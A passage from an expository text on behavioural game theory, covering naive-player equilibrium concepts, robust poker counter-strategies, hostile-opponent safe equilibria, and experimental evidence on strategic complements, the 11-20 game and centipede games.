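The first term comes from her own slips, so she can't influence it. For any λ below 1, she therefore chooses σᵢ as a best response to opponents who each play naively with probability λ, which is the NLK condition. So σ is an NLK equilibrium exactly when x is an equilibrium of the perturbed game. As λ approaches 0, the difference between σ and x disappears, and any limit is trembling-hand perfect.

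We can also reach every perfect equilibrium this way, but we may have to choose the naive strategy for that equilibrium and vary it as λ shrinks. Suppose a row player chooses A or B, and the column player always does best with Left. A and B give the row player the same payoff against Left, but A gives her 1 more than B against Middle and 2 less against Right. Both A with Left and B with Left are perfect equilibria, because A is better if slips to Middle are more than twice as likely as slips to Right, and B is better if they are less than twice as likely. With uniform naive play, we reach only B with Left.

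The link fails under a common draw with three or more players. Suppose two players each have a dominant strategy, and the third is indifferent between Bold and Safe if they both use it. Bold pays her 1 less than Safe if exactly one of them slips and plays the other strategy, and 3 more if both do. When slips are rare and independent, a double slip is far less likely than a single one, so Safe is better. Under a common draw, however, her opponents are either both sophisticated or both tossing coins. A single slip is then only twice as likely as a double one, so Bold is better at every λ above 0. As λ goes to 0, the NLK equilibria therefore converge to an equilibrium in which she plays Bold, which isn't trembling-hand perfect.

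Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria of strategic-form games are admissible, meaning no player uses a weakly dominated strategy (one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). The chain store's empty threat in the single-town game is weakly dominated, which is why coin-tossing competitors ruled it out.

When players move in turn, a naive player's early moves are evidence about her later ones, because she is naive for the whole game. Selten's slips, by contrast, are independent from move to move, so past slips don't help predict what a player will do next. In the six-node centipede game, a sophisticated A passes at the first node if λ is above 2.3 per cent. If λ is instead the chance that the player at each node slips and tosses a coin, players who don't slip take the money at once unless λ is above 2/7, or about 29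 per cent.

Nobody estimates the size of a tremble, because only the limit matters. According to *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, an equilibrium that fails the test can't be a good prediction under any theory in which mistakes are improbable but possible.

### Exploiting a poker opponent without losing too much

A poker program can compute a best response to a model of its opponent, but that response may lose heavily if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, use a weight to limit these losses. They imagine that we have studied an old version of the opponent's program and that we expect the new version to play 75 per cent of hands the same way.

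Let the model be a fixed strategy, σ_fix. The opponent must follow it with probability p and can otherwise play as he likes. In equilibrium, his free play is a best response to our program's strategy, and our program's strategy is a best response to his overall mixture. Johanson and colleagues call our program's strategy a restricted Nash response. In NLK terms, our program has a belief weight of p and the opponent has a belief weight of 0.

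Their main theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. Let v be our equilibrium payoff. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its payoff falls below v against a best-responding opponent. They prove that for any p above 0, a restricted Nash response with exploitability ε does at least as well against the model as any other strategy with exploitability at most ε.

The proof is short. Call the restricted Nash response r. When p is 1, r is simply a best response to the model. When p is below 1, the opponent's free play is the worst possible for us, because his gain is our loss, so r earns

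$$p\,u(r,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy r′ with exploitability of at most ε earns at least p·u(r′, σ_fix) + (1 − p)(v − ε) against the same opponent. But r′ can't earn more than r, because r is a best response to this opponent. Cancelling the common term gives u(r, σ_fix) ≥ u(r′, σ_fix).

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the model assigns probability 1/2 to Rock and 1/4 each to Paper and Scissors.

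| p | Restricted Nash response | Average winnings against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each option one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock one third, Paper two thirds | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always Paper | 1/4 | 1 |

When p is below two thirds, we gain nothing from the model because the opponent can offset its bias by playing Rock less often in his free play. The middle row shows that the method is useful because the restricted Nash response wins 1/6 against the model with an exploitability of one third. Playing the equilibrium strategy two thirds of the time and Paper the rest is equally exploitable but wins only 1/12 against the model.

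Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven programs. They played all of these responses against the seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for five of the seven. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

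| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average against all eight | Near-equilibrium program: against that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
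| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were built for and usually lost to the rest. The restricted responses did about as well overall as the near-equilibrium program, averaging between 43 and 78 compared with its 56, and did much better than it against their own targets.

The restricted responses were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. S1239 and S1399 are almost the same program. Against S1239, the best response built for S1399 won 75, compared with 106 for the one built for S1239 itself. The corresponding restricted responses won 105 and 111.

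An opponent in a competition is unlikely to match any model exactly, so Johanson and colleagues also let a program switch among four counter-strategies during a match, depending on which was doing best. They tested it against two programs from other teams. The switching program won more than the near-equilibrium program when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

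The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed the strategies in a simplified version with about 6 billion. The theorem applies to that version, and exploitability in the full game may differ.

Johanson and Bowling's later paper, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, handles models built from limited data by making the weight depend on the number of observations of the opponent in each situation. More recent programs search only a limited number of moves ahead, so they can use the method in games too large to solve in full.

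### Hostile opponents

In the safe equilibrium of Ganzfried, irrational opponents are hostile instead of naive. Let wᵢ be the probability that player i is hostile. Player i's overall strategy is then

$$\sigma_i=w_i\tau_i+(1-w_i)\rho_i,$$

where ρᵢ is a best response to the other player's overall strategy, and τᵢ makes the other player's payoff as low as possible.

Ganzfried's existence proof treats the rational and hostile halves of each player as separate players. The rational half of player 1 chooses ρ₁ and receives w₂u₁(ρ₁, τ₂) + (1 − w₂)u₁(ρ₁, ρ₂). The hostile half chooses τ₁ and receives −w₂u₂(τ₁, τ₂) − (1 − w₂)u₂(τ₁, ρ₂). The payoffs for player 2's halves mirror these. Given a Nash equilibrium of this four-player game, mixing the strategies of each player's two halves gives a safe equilibrium. With n players, Ganzfried singles out one player to protect and splits each of the others,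 which makes 2n − 1 players.

In chicken, a hostile opponent always chooses Hawk, because that lowers the other player's payoff whatever she does. When only the opponent might be hostile, the other player always chooses Dove once w, the weight on hostility, is above two thirds. If the opponent might toss a coin instead, she always chooses Hawk once λ, the weight on coin-tossing, is above two thirds. The same weight can therefore lead to opposite choices, so we learn little from it until we know what kind of opponent it refers to.

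The opponent in Ganzfried's security game is hostile and adapts. A defender guards one of three targets, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend 1** | 4, −3 | −1, 1 | −7, 2 |
| **Defend 2** | −5, 5 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 |
| **Defend 3** | −9, 1 | −1, 8 | 9, −4 |

Only the attacker may be hostile. The defender's strategy changes at two values of w.

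| Probability that the attacker is hostile | Defend 1 | Defend 2 | Defend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 (Nash) | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Above 0.569 (maximin) | 61% | 1% | 37% |

The last row is the maximin strategy, which gives the defender the highest payoff she can guarantee against any attacker.

Both thresholds follow from the attacker's Nash strategy, which is to attack the three targets with probabilities 0.314, 0.431 and 0.255, leaving the defender indifferent about what to guard. A hostile attacker facing the Nash defence always chooses target 1, and the defender then loses about 3.06 on average. While w is below 0.314, rational attackers can offset this by attacking target 1 less often, so the overall pattern of attacks stays the same and the defender has no reason to change.

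When w is above 0.314, rational attackers avoid target 1. The defender guards it more, until a hostile attacker does as much damage at target 3 as at target 1. Rational attackers divide their attacks between targets 2 and 3. Once w is above 0.569, rational attackers make up less than 0.431 of all attackers and choose only target 2. Hostile attackers then have to spread their attacks over all three targets, which they are willing to do only if the defender uses her maximin strategy.

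The overall pattern of attacks and the defender's average payoff, about −0.96, are therefore the same at every w. The maximin strategy guarantees her exactly this payoff, so in this game she could use it without estimating w and do no worse than in any of these equilibria.

### What would make a weight wrong?

In an NLK model, a λ of 0.5 is a wrong belief if 80 per cent of opponents are naive, and a player with enough data could discover the error. In the tracing procedure, the theorist passes through 0.5 on the way to 0, so data on how many opponents are naive couldn't show that value to be wrong. She can be wrong about the prior, if the players wouldn't start their reasoning there. With trembling hands, a single value of λ is neither right nor wrong, but the theorist would be mistaken to stop at a value that is too large and treat the result as the limit.

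For a restricted Nash response, p can be a bad choice even if it is correct. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors follows the model on 75 per cent of plays and chooses at random on the rest. A p of 0.75 describes him accurately, but the restricted Nash response wins 0.125 per play against him, while always choosing Paper wins 0.1875. The restricted Nash response gives up some winnings to guard against free play designed to beat it, but this opponent's free play is random.

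Johanson and colleagues introduce p as the share of hands that the opponent will play as before, but in their experiments they choose, for each opponent, the value that gives an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game. A p chosen this way is therefore wrong if it exposes the program to more or less risk than its designers intended.

The weight in a safe equilibrium is harder to judge because it is used in two ways. Ganzfried describes it as a belief about whether the opponent is irrational, but also suggests that we may want a larger value in national security or driving, where mistakes can kill people. If the payoffs already account for those deaths, higher stakes are no reason to think that an attacker is more likely to be hostile. Raising w because the stakes are higher makes it a safety margin, and evidence about how many attackers are hostile isn't enough to determine how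 large that margin should be.

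## How far do naive players move the overall outcome?

In chicken, sophisticated players can offset the coin-tossers exactly if their λ is correct and below two thirds. In the guessing game, a player who expects some high guesses has a reason to guess higher too, which adds to the effect of the naive guesses. How much naive players move the average therefore depends on how others want to respond to them.

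### Complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when others do more, and strategic substitutes if she wants to do less. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, use competition between firms as an example. Prices are often complements, because a firm has reason to cut its price when its competitors cut theirs. Quantities are typically substitutes, because a firm has reason to produce less when its competitors produce more.

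*Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) defines complements using derivatives. If xᵢ is player i's action and xⱼ is another player's, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\ge 0,$$

so a higher xⱼ never reduces what player i gains by raising xᵢ. For substitutes, the inequality points the other way.

Adding naive players doesn't turn complements into substitutes. The sign of the cross-partial derivative of a player's payoff determines which of the two the actions are. In the transformed game, the naive bonus depends only on the player's own action, so it drops out of this derivative. With two players, this leaves the original derivative multiplied by 1 − λ.

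### The effect on the average

Suppose that a player's best response is

$$x=\theta+b\times(\text{the average she expects from the others}),$$

with b between −1 and 1. This is the case if, for example, she loses the square of the distance between her choice and θ plus b times the others' actual average. Actions are complements if b is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Only the expected average matters, so common and independent draws give the same answer. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses θ/(1 − b).

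Let d be the average distance of naive choices from the Nash action, let s be the distance of sophisticated choices from it, and let λ equal ρ. Sophisticated players expect the average to be off by λd + (1 − λ)s, and they respond to a fraction b of that:

$$s=b\,[\lambda d+(1-\lambda)s],\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{b\lambda d}{1-b(1-\lambda)}.$$

The population average is then off by

$$\lambda d+(1-\lambda)s=\frac{\lambda d}{1-b(1-\lambda)}.$$

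For example, suppose players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the Nash action is 60, as it is both when θ is 20 and b is 2/3 and when θ is 100 and b is −2/3. Half the players are naive and choose uniformly at random, so their average is 50. If the sophisticated players ignored them and chose 60, the overall average would fall from 60 to 55.

With complements, sophisticated players choose 55 and the average falls by 7.5. The initial fall of 5 leads each of them to lower their choice by two thirds of 5. They are half the population, so this lowers the average by another third of 5, they lower their choices again, and so on. The total fall is 5 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …), or 7.5.

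With substitutes, sophisticated players want to choose higher numbers when the average falls. They choose 62.5, and the average falls by only 3.75. The sum has the same terms as before, but with alternating signs.

| Share of naive players | Fall in the average with complements (b = 2/3) | If sophisticated players ignored them | Fall with substitutes (b = −2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
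| 50% | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 9.64 | 9 | 8.44 |

With complements, the first few naive players have the largest effect per person. When 10 per cent of the population is naive, the outcome falls by a quarter as much as it would if everyone were naive. With substitutes, a few sophisticated players have a disproportionately large effect. When they make up 10 per cent of the population, they prevent about 16 per cent of the fall, compared with less than 4 per cent with complements.

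### Haltiwanger and Waldman's result

John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman established this contrast in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and applied it to macroeconomics in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). In their models, as Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues describe them in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (2019), naive agents follow some known default behaviour. Sophisticated agents maximise their payoffs knowing what share of agents is naive, so λ equals ρ. The overall outcome is further from the rational equilibrium with complements than with substitutes, and with complements the influence of naive agents is more than proportional to their share.

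Haltiwanger and Waldman also studied how quickly an economy adjusts when some people have adaptive expectations, meaning that they expect the others to do what they did last time. These people do respond to the past, but their choice in any one period is fixed before the period begins, so we can apply the formula to each period in turn. If the average was off by D last period, adaptive players are now off by bD, and the new average is off by

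$$\frac{\lambda b}{1-b(1-\lambda)}\,D.$$

When half the population is adaptive, the gap halves every period if b is 2/3. If b is −2/3, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size and changes sign every period. If everyone is adaptive, the gap shrinks by a third each period in both cases, so the difference in speed comes from the sophisticated players.

### Prices after an announced shock

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested this prediction in an experiment. They put 76 students into groups of four that stayed together for 30 periods. In each period, every player chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated the average price she expected from the other three. Her payoff depended on her own price, the others' average price and a "money supply".

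After period 15, Fehr and Tyran halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They gave everyone the new payoff tables before the next choice, so a group with correct expectations would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

Ten groups played a version with complements and nine played one with substitutes. For each increase of 1 in the others' average, the best response rose by 1 with complements and fell by 1 with substitutes, except close to the equilibrium and at very high prices. After the shock, both versions had the same equilibrium, and any given error in predicting the others' average reduced a player's payoff by the same amount in both.

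| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period after the shock | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.2 below |
| Average expectation in that period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price in that period | 23% | 67% |
| The same, two periods later | 28% | 92% |
| Periods in which the average price differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

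After the shock, more than 80 per cent of choices were exact best responses to the player's stated expectation. The slow fall in prices with complements therefore came from players expecting others to keep their prices high. When the others' average was too high, the best response was, on average, only one unit below it.

Part of the delay came from money illusion, which here means treating a payoff in inflated currency as a real gain. The payoff tables in the main experiment showed nominal amounts, which players had to divide by the others' average price to find their real earnings. When Fehr and Tyran showed other groups real payoffs instead, prices under complements were significantly too high for four periods rather than eight.

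Haltiwanger and Waldman's model predicts that groups with the same mix of players reach equilibrium at different speeds under substitutes and complements. In Fehr and Tyran's simulations, a group with three adaptive players and one rational player reaches equilibrium in period 18 with substitutes and in period 26 with complements. But no single mix fits the data for both. A mix with one adaptive player in four fits the substitutes data well, but with complements it predicts full adjustment by period 19, eight periods too early.

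The share of naive players seems to depend on the game. When Fehr and Tyran fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the first prices after the shock, they estimated that 61 per cent of players were at level 0 with complements and 8 per cent with substitutes.

They suggest that people are more careful when naive expectations lead to larger errors. If all four players expect the others to keep their old prices, each misjudges the others' average by 2 with complements and by 22 or more with substitutes. Similarly, in the linear example, when half the population is naive, a player who chooses 50 misses her best choice by 5 with complements and by 12.5 with substitutes. If this explanation is right, an estimate of λ or ρ from one game may not hold in another, even with the same people.

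### Does the difference appear in other experiments?

Hanaki and colleagues used the two games from the linear example, with targets of 20 plus two thirds of the others' average (complements) and 100 minus two thirds of it (substitutes), but gave a prize only to the player closest to her target. Under this rule, the best response in a large group is close to the linear one. More than 1,000 people took part, in groups of 2 to 16. In groups of five or more, choices were significantly further from the equilibrium of 60 with complements than with substitutes. The difference was not significant in smaller groups.

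With two players, theory predicts no difference between the games, because whoever is closer to 60 wins in both. Let y₁ and y₂ be the players' distances from 60, with a minus sign for choices below it. Player 1 wins if (y₁ − by₂)² < (y₂ − by₁)². The y₁y₂ terms cancel, which leaves y₁² < y₂² whether b is 2/3 or −2/3. For groups of three or four, theory does predict a difference, but Hanaki and colleagues didn't find one.

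They also describe experiments by other researchers in which people repeatedly forecast an asset's price and their forecasts determine that price. When high forecasts lower the price, it quickly settles at the rational level. When high forecasts raise the price, it often swings widely, in patterns that resemble bubbles and crashes.

The slope of the best response may not account for all of Fehr and Tyran's result. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that certain entries in the payoff tables attracted players' attention, and that these focal points differed between the two versions. Changing them reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59 per cent.

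### What if sophisticated players misjudge the naive share?

If λ differs from ρ, the average is off by

$$\rho d+(1-\rho)\,\frac{b\lambda d}{1-b(1-\lambda)}.$$

With complements, a higher λ always moves the average further from the Nash action. Sophisticated players can move it even when there are no naive players. In the linear example, if everyone is sophisticated and has a λ of 0.5, they all choose 55, which is 5 below the Nash action.

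With substitutes, raising λ first brings the average closer to 60 and can then push it above 60. If ρ is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, naive players average 50, sophisticated players choose 62.5, and the population average is exactly 60. An observer who saw only the average would not notice that the sophisticated players all overestimate the naive share and choose more than 60. If ρ is 0 and λ is still 0.5, the average rises to 62.5.

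An earlier pricing experiment by Fehr and Tyran suggests that, in practice, most of the effect can come from what people believe about others. In a game with complements, groups of four people with nominal payoff tables took a long time to lower their prices after a shock, and their incomes fell by roughly half while they adjusted. When one person instead played with three computers, and knew that they would respond optimally, she adjusted quickly. Few people seem to have been badly confused themselves, but many expected others to be.

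### Who gains and who loses?

The squared-distance payoffs in the linear example only penalise a player for missing her own target, so nobody cares directly whether the average is high or low. Firms do care about their competitors' prices and quantities. Suppose that firms meet in pairs, have no costs, and play one of two games:

- **Quantities (substitutes):** the market price is 90 minus the total quantity that the two firms produce.
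- **Prices (complements):** each firm sells 30 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price.

In both games, the Nash action is 30 and each firm earns 900. If half the firms are naive, and the sophisticated firms know this, average profits are as follows.

| Game | Naive action | Sophisticated action | Sophisticated profit | Naive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 45 | 27 | 729 | 405 |
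| Quantities | 15 | 33 | 1,089 | 765 |
| Prices | 45 | 35 | 1,225 | 1,125 |
| Prices | 15 | 25 | 625 | 525 |

Sophisticated firms always earn more than naive ones, but they can still earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. This happens when naive firms produce too much or charge too little. Sophisticated firms gain when naive firms produce too little or charge too much. When naive firms charge too much, even they earn more than 900, at buyers' expense, because their naive and sophisticated rivals also charge higher prices.

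Gains like these make experiments harder to interpret, because players may set high prices to cooperate rather than because they are naive or expect others to be. In pilot sessions with a more realistic market, Fehr and Tyran found that players tried hard to collude after the shock. They therefore designed their main experiment so that no outcome could make everyone better off than they would be at the equilibrium.

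### Where the linear formula breaks down

A linear response with b below 1 gives a single equilibrium. If the response is steeper over part of the range, there can be several equilibria, and a slightly larger share of naive players can move the population from one to another. In the three-player stag hunt with a common draw, sophisticated players can no longer all choose Stag once λ passes 0.533. If λ equals ρ, the share of the population choosing Stag drops from 73 to 27 per cent at that point.

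Groups can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran describe a pricing game with a good equilibrium at low prices and a bad one at high prices, where nominal payoffs are high but real payoffs are low. Groups with real payoff tables quickly reached the good equilibrium, while groups with nominal tables drifted to the bad one. Some players tried for several periods to lead their group out of the bad equilibrium by setting very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up. Almost everyone learned to play the good equilibrium when their opponents were computers programmed to play rationally.

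A player may also need to know more than the expected average. In *Price stickiness and strategic uncertainty*, Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues ran a pricing game with 270 students in which charging too little reduced a player's payoff much more than charging too much. A player who is unsure about others' prices then has a reason to keep her own high, even if her estimate of their average is correct. With complements, prices were slow to fall after a cut in costs but not slow to rise after an increase. Funaki and colleagues conclude from sessions with symmetric payoffs that complements alone don't cause the delay. They report that Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2021), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, also found much slower adjustment after downward shocks.

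Finally, naive errors may cancel out. If naive choices average 60 in the linear example, d is 0 and the population average stays at 60 for every b and λ. But this result relies on linear responses. Suppose farmers plant one field for every dollar they expect the price of wheat to be above $10. If they all expect $10, they plant nothing. If half expect $14 and half expect $6, the average expectation is still $10, but farmers plant two fields each on average. *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) finds that when expectations are correct only on average, the equilibrium typically differs systematically from the one where each person's expectations are correct.

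## How well do these concepts predict what people do?

Levin and Zhang fitted NLK to published data on money requests, centipede games and auctions by searching for the λ that best matched the choices. They looked more briefly at a guessing game, but did not search for the best λ there because they did not solve for the equilibrium at intermediate values. In every case they assumed that naive players choose uniformly at random.

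### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the money request game, in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, to make it easy to count people's steps of reasoning. Each player asks for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 20 more if she asked for exactly one less than the other player. The players were 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

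To find the equilibrium, let βⱼ be the probability that a sophisticated player asks for j. A naive player asks for any given number one time in ten, so asking for j − 1 earns a sophisticated player, on average,

$$j-1+20\left[\frac{\lambda}{10}+(1-\lambda)\beta_j\right].$$

Asking for 20 earns exactly 20. Suppose λ is below one half. If sophisticated players never asked for 20, asking for 19 would earn only 19 + 2λ, which is less than 20. They would then never ask for 19 either, and the same argument would rule out 18, 17 and every other number. So they must sometimes ask for 20, and any other number they use must also earn 20. This gives

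$$\beta_j=\frac{21-j-2\lambda}{20(1-\lambda)}\qquad\text{for } j=16,\dots,20.$$

The remaining probability, (5 − 10λ)/(20(1 − λ)), goes to 15. Anything lower earns less than 20.

When λ reaches one half, sophisticated players stop asking for 15 or 20. They drop 16 when λ reaches 0.7, 17 at 0.85 and 18 at 0.95, which leaves only 19.

The table compares several models' predictions with the students' choices. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual percentages, averaged over the ten numbers.

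| | Free parameters | 11–15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students' choices (%)** | – | 14 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 | – |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 137.2 |
| NLK, λ = 0.6585, no naive players | 1 | 0 | 12 | 44 | 29 | 15 | 0 | 28.39 |
| NLK, λ = ρ = 0.70 | 1 | 35 | 7 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 38.20 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 2.36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 26 | 22 | 9 | 32.9 |
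| Levels 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 39 | 21 | 0 | 35.93 |
| NLK, λ = 0.734, ρ = 0.344 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 32 | 28 | 16 | 3 | 5.58 |
| Levels 1 to 3 and a uniform level 0 | 3 | 19 | 4 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 3.7 |

NLK, with one parameter, has an error about 21 per cent lower than the best mix of levels 1 to 3 (Levin and Zhang report 23 per cent), which has two free parameters because its three shares must add up to 1. The cognitive hierarchy model, also with one parameter, does nearly as well as NLK when it uses Arad and Rubinstein's estimate of τ and a level 0 that asks for 20.

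Adding naive players to the population improves the fit far more, lowering NLK's error to 5.58. Levin and Zhang compare this with a level-k mix that has no level-0 players. Adding level-0 players to that mix lowers its error to 3.7 but requires a third parameter. We can infer very little from the difference between 5.58 and 3.7, because even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have an average error of about 7 in a sample of 108 people.

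If λ must equal ρ, the model fits worse than the level-k mix. Sophisticated players then compensate for naive ones, as they do in chicken. For any λ up to one half, the population as a whole requests each number from 16 to 20 exactly as often as in the Nash equilibrium, which is far from what the students did.

After the students chose, Arad and Rubinstein asked them to explain why. Many of those who asked for 16 or less said that they had guessed, which supports including some naive players. Almost all of those who asked for 18 or 19 described steps of reasoning, as did 77 per cent of those who asked for 17. A typical explanation for 18 was that most people would expect requests of 20 and so ask for 19. This sounds more like a level-2 player than an NLK player who is indifferent between three numbers, although people may leave their doubts out of a short explanation.

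### Adding errors

Levin and Zhang also fitted versions in which players make errors. They used the logistic rule, in which the probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to e^(η × its expected payoff). The higher η is, the closer choices come to a best response.

With these errors, the best-fitting λ rises to 0.85, and the mix of levels 1 to 3 fits better than NLK. Levin and Zhang compare the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better and each extra parameter adds about 4.7 in a sample of this size. The level-k mix scores 409.6 with three parameters, and NLK scores 429.5 with two.

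NLK does badly here partly because Levin and Zhang solve for the equilibrium without errors and add the errors afterwards. With a λ of 0.85, the requests 17, 18 and 19 earn the same, so the logistic rule makes them equally likely, at about 21 per cent each. The students chose 19 much less often than 17 or 18. The model without errors can match that pattern, because the equilibrium itself determines how often players choose each number.

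Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes errors part of the equilibrium. In the logistic version, player i chooses strategy s with probability

$$p_i(s)=\frac{e^{\eta u_i(s,p_{-i})}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\eta u_i(s',p_{-i})}},$$

where p₋ᵢ is how the others actually play, errors included. Everyone makes errors and everyone correctly predicts how often the others will. As Goeree and García-Pola (2023) explain in *S Equilibrium*, this keeps the assumption of correct beliefs from Nash equilibrium and relaxes only the assumption that people choose their best option. NLK does the reverse.

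### The weight depends on the naive strategy

The estimates so far assume that naive players choose uniformly. If naive players always ask for 20, as Arad and Rubinstein assumed, the λ that best fits the students' choices falls from 0.66 to 0.15, and the error falls slightly to 27.4. The same choices can therefore fit a belief that most opponents are naive or that few are, depending on how naive players are assumed to choose.

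Jacob Goeree and colleagues separate the two assumptions with a variant of the game. Ten boxes in a row show the numbers 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of her opponent's. The best response to 20 is now 11, and a level-k player who starts from 20 would need nine steps to reach 19, yet most people pick 19 or 20.

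With uniform naive play, NLK can explain why 19 is popular. Picking 19 earns 19 + 2λ, because a naive opponent may pick 18 and no one can win the bonus against 19, which has no box to its left. For any λ above one half, the only equilibrium is for all sophisticated players to pick 19. With the λ of 0.66 or 0.73 from the original game, NLK therefore predicts the popularity of 19 here without refitting, but it doesn't explain why so many people pick 20. If naive players instead always pick 20 and λ is 0.15, sophisticated players choose among 20, 11 and 12 and never pick 19.

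*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with 72 students in teams of two. Before the team decided, each student sent her teammate a suggested choice and a message arguing for it. Research assistants used the messages to judge how many steps of reasoning each student had taken and what she expected naive players to choose.

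They classified 31 of the students as level 0. Of these, 12 suggested 20, eight suggested 19 and the rest suggested various lower numbers. The other students' beliefs about naive play matched neither these choices nor the assumption that naive players always pick 20. In a guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, by contrast, beliefs and naive play agreed fairly well. Students expected naive guesses to average 57.6 and the actual average was 49.8, but the two distributions did not differ significantly.

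Only 11 of the same 72 students were at level 0 in the guessing game, so the share of naive players was 15 per cent in that game, compared with 43 per cent in the other. As in Fehr and Tyran's pricing experiment, the naive share seems to depend on the game.

### The centipede game

For the centipede game, Levin and Zhang used data from an experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, who matched students and chess players in different combinations and told them who they were facing. They also used data that Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff collected from chess players in the field.

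The errors in the next table are the average difference between the predicted and actual probability of taking the money at each node, with more weight on nodes that more games reached.

| First and second mover | Best λ | NLK error | Best single level | Its error | Error of best mix of levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, student | 0.35 | 0.163 | 3 | 0.213 | 0.157 |
| Student, chess player | 0.10 | 0.236 | 5 | 0.366 | 0.395 |
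| Chess player, student | 0.10 | 0.262 | 4 | 0.395 | 0.387 |
| Chess player, chess player | 0 | 0.277 | 6 or higher | 0.277 | 0.716 |
| Chess players in the field | 0.50 | 0.132 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

(For students facing chess players, Levin and Zhang name level 4 as the best single level, but by their own figures level 5 fits better.)

NLK does better than any single-level model except among the laboratory chess players, where both models reduce to Nash equilibrium. The mix of levels, which has one more parameter, does better than NLK in two of the five data sets. In the other three it is at a disadvantage because it stops at level 3, while the single-level models fit those data best at higher levels.

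The estimated λ of 0 for chess players may be a result of how Levin and Zhang searched, because they tried only multiples of 0.05. At a λ of 0.02, there is an equilibrium in which sophisticated players take with probabilities of about 0.89, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.88 at the first four nodes. The chess players took at rates of 0.73, 0.64, 0.90 and 1. The error for this λ is about 0.16, compared with 0.28 for Nash equilibrium. Even chess players seem to have allowed for a small chance that their opponent would pass.

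We can see the effect of beliefs without fitting a model. Students took the money at the first node 3 per cent of the time against other students and 30 per cent of the time against chess players. Chess players did so 38 per cent of the time against students and 73 per cent of the time against other chess players. Changing only the opponent changed how people played, as we would expect if λ depends on the opponent.

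But the basic model doesn't predict the 30 per cent. If λ is above 2.3 per cent, a sophisticated player always passes at the first node, and below that she usually takes. When λ is 10 per cent, more than half of the remaining error for the mixed pairs comes from the first node. Letting λ differ between players would help, since some students facing a chess player might be below the threshold and others above it.

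The results for the two groups of chess players are harder to reconcile. Players in the laboratory took at the first node 73 per cent of the time against one another, but players in the field did so only 4 per cent of the time. Levin and Zhang say that different beliefs can explain the gap, and a λ of 0.5 fits the field data well. But nobody measured those beliefs, so the evidence that the field players had a higher λ is the behaviour that λ is supposed to explain.

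Some players may have passed out of generosity. In the field, 19 games reached the last node, and the player there passed in seven of them. Passing there halves his own payoff and multiplies the other player's by eight. A selfish sophisticated player never does this, whatever his λ. A coin-tosser does it half the time, and someone who values each dollar that goes to the other player at more than 29 cents might do it too. If opponents expect such generosity, they will also pass at earlier nodes, and an analyst who assumes that everyone is selfish will mistake this for a belief in naive players. Arad and Rubinstein avoided this problem in the 11–20 game, where winning the bonus takes nothing from the other player.

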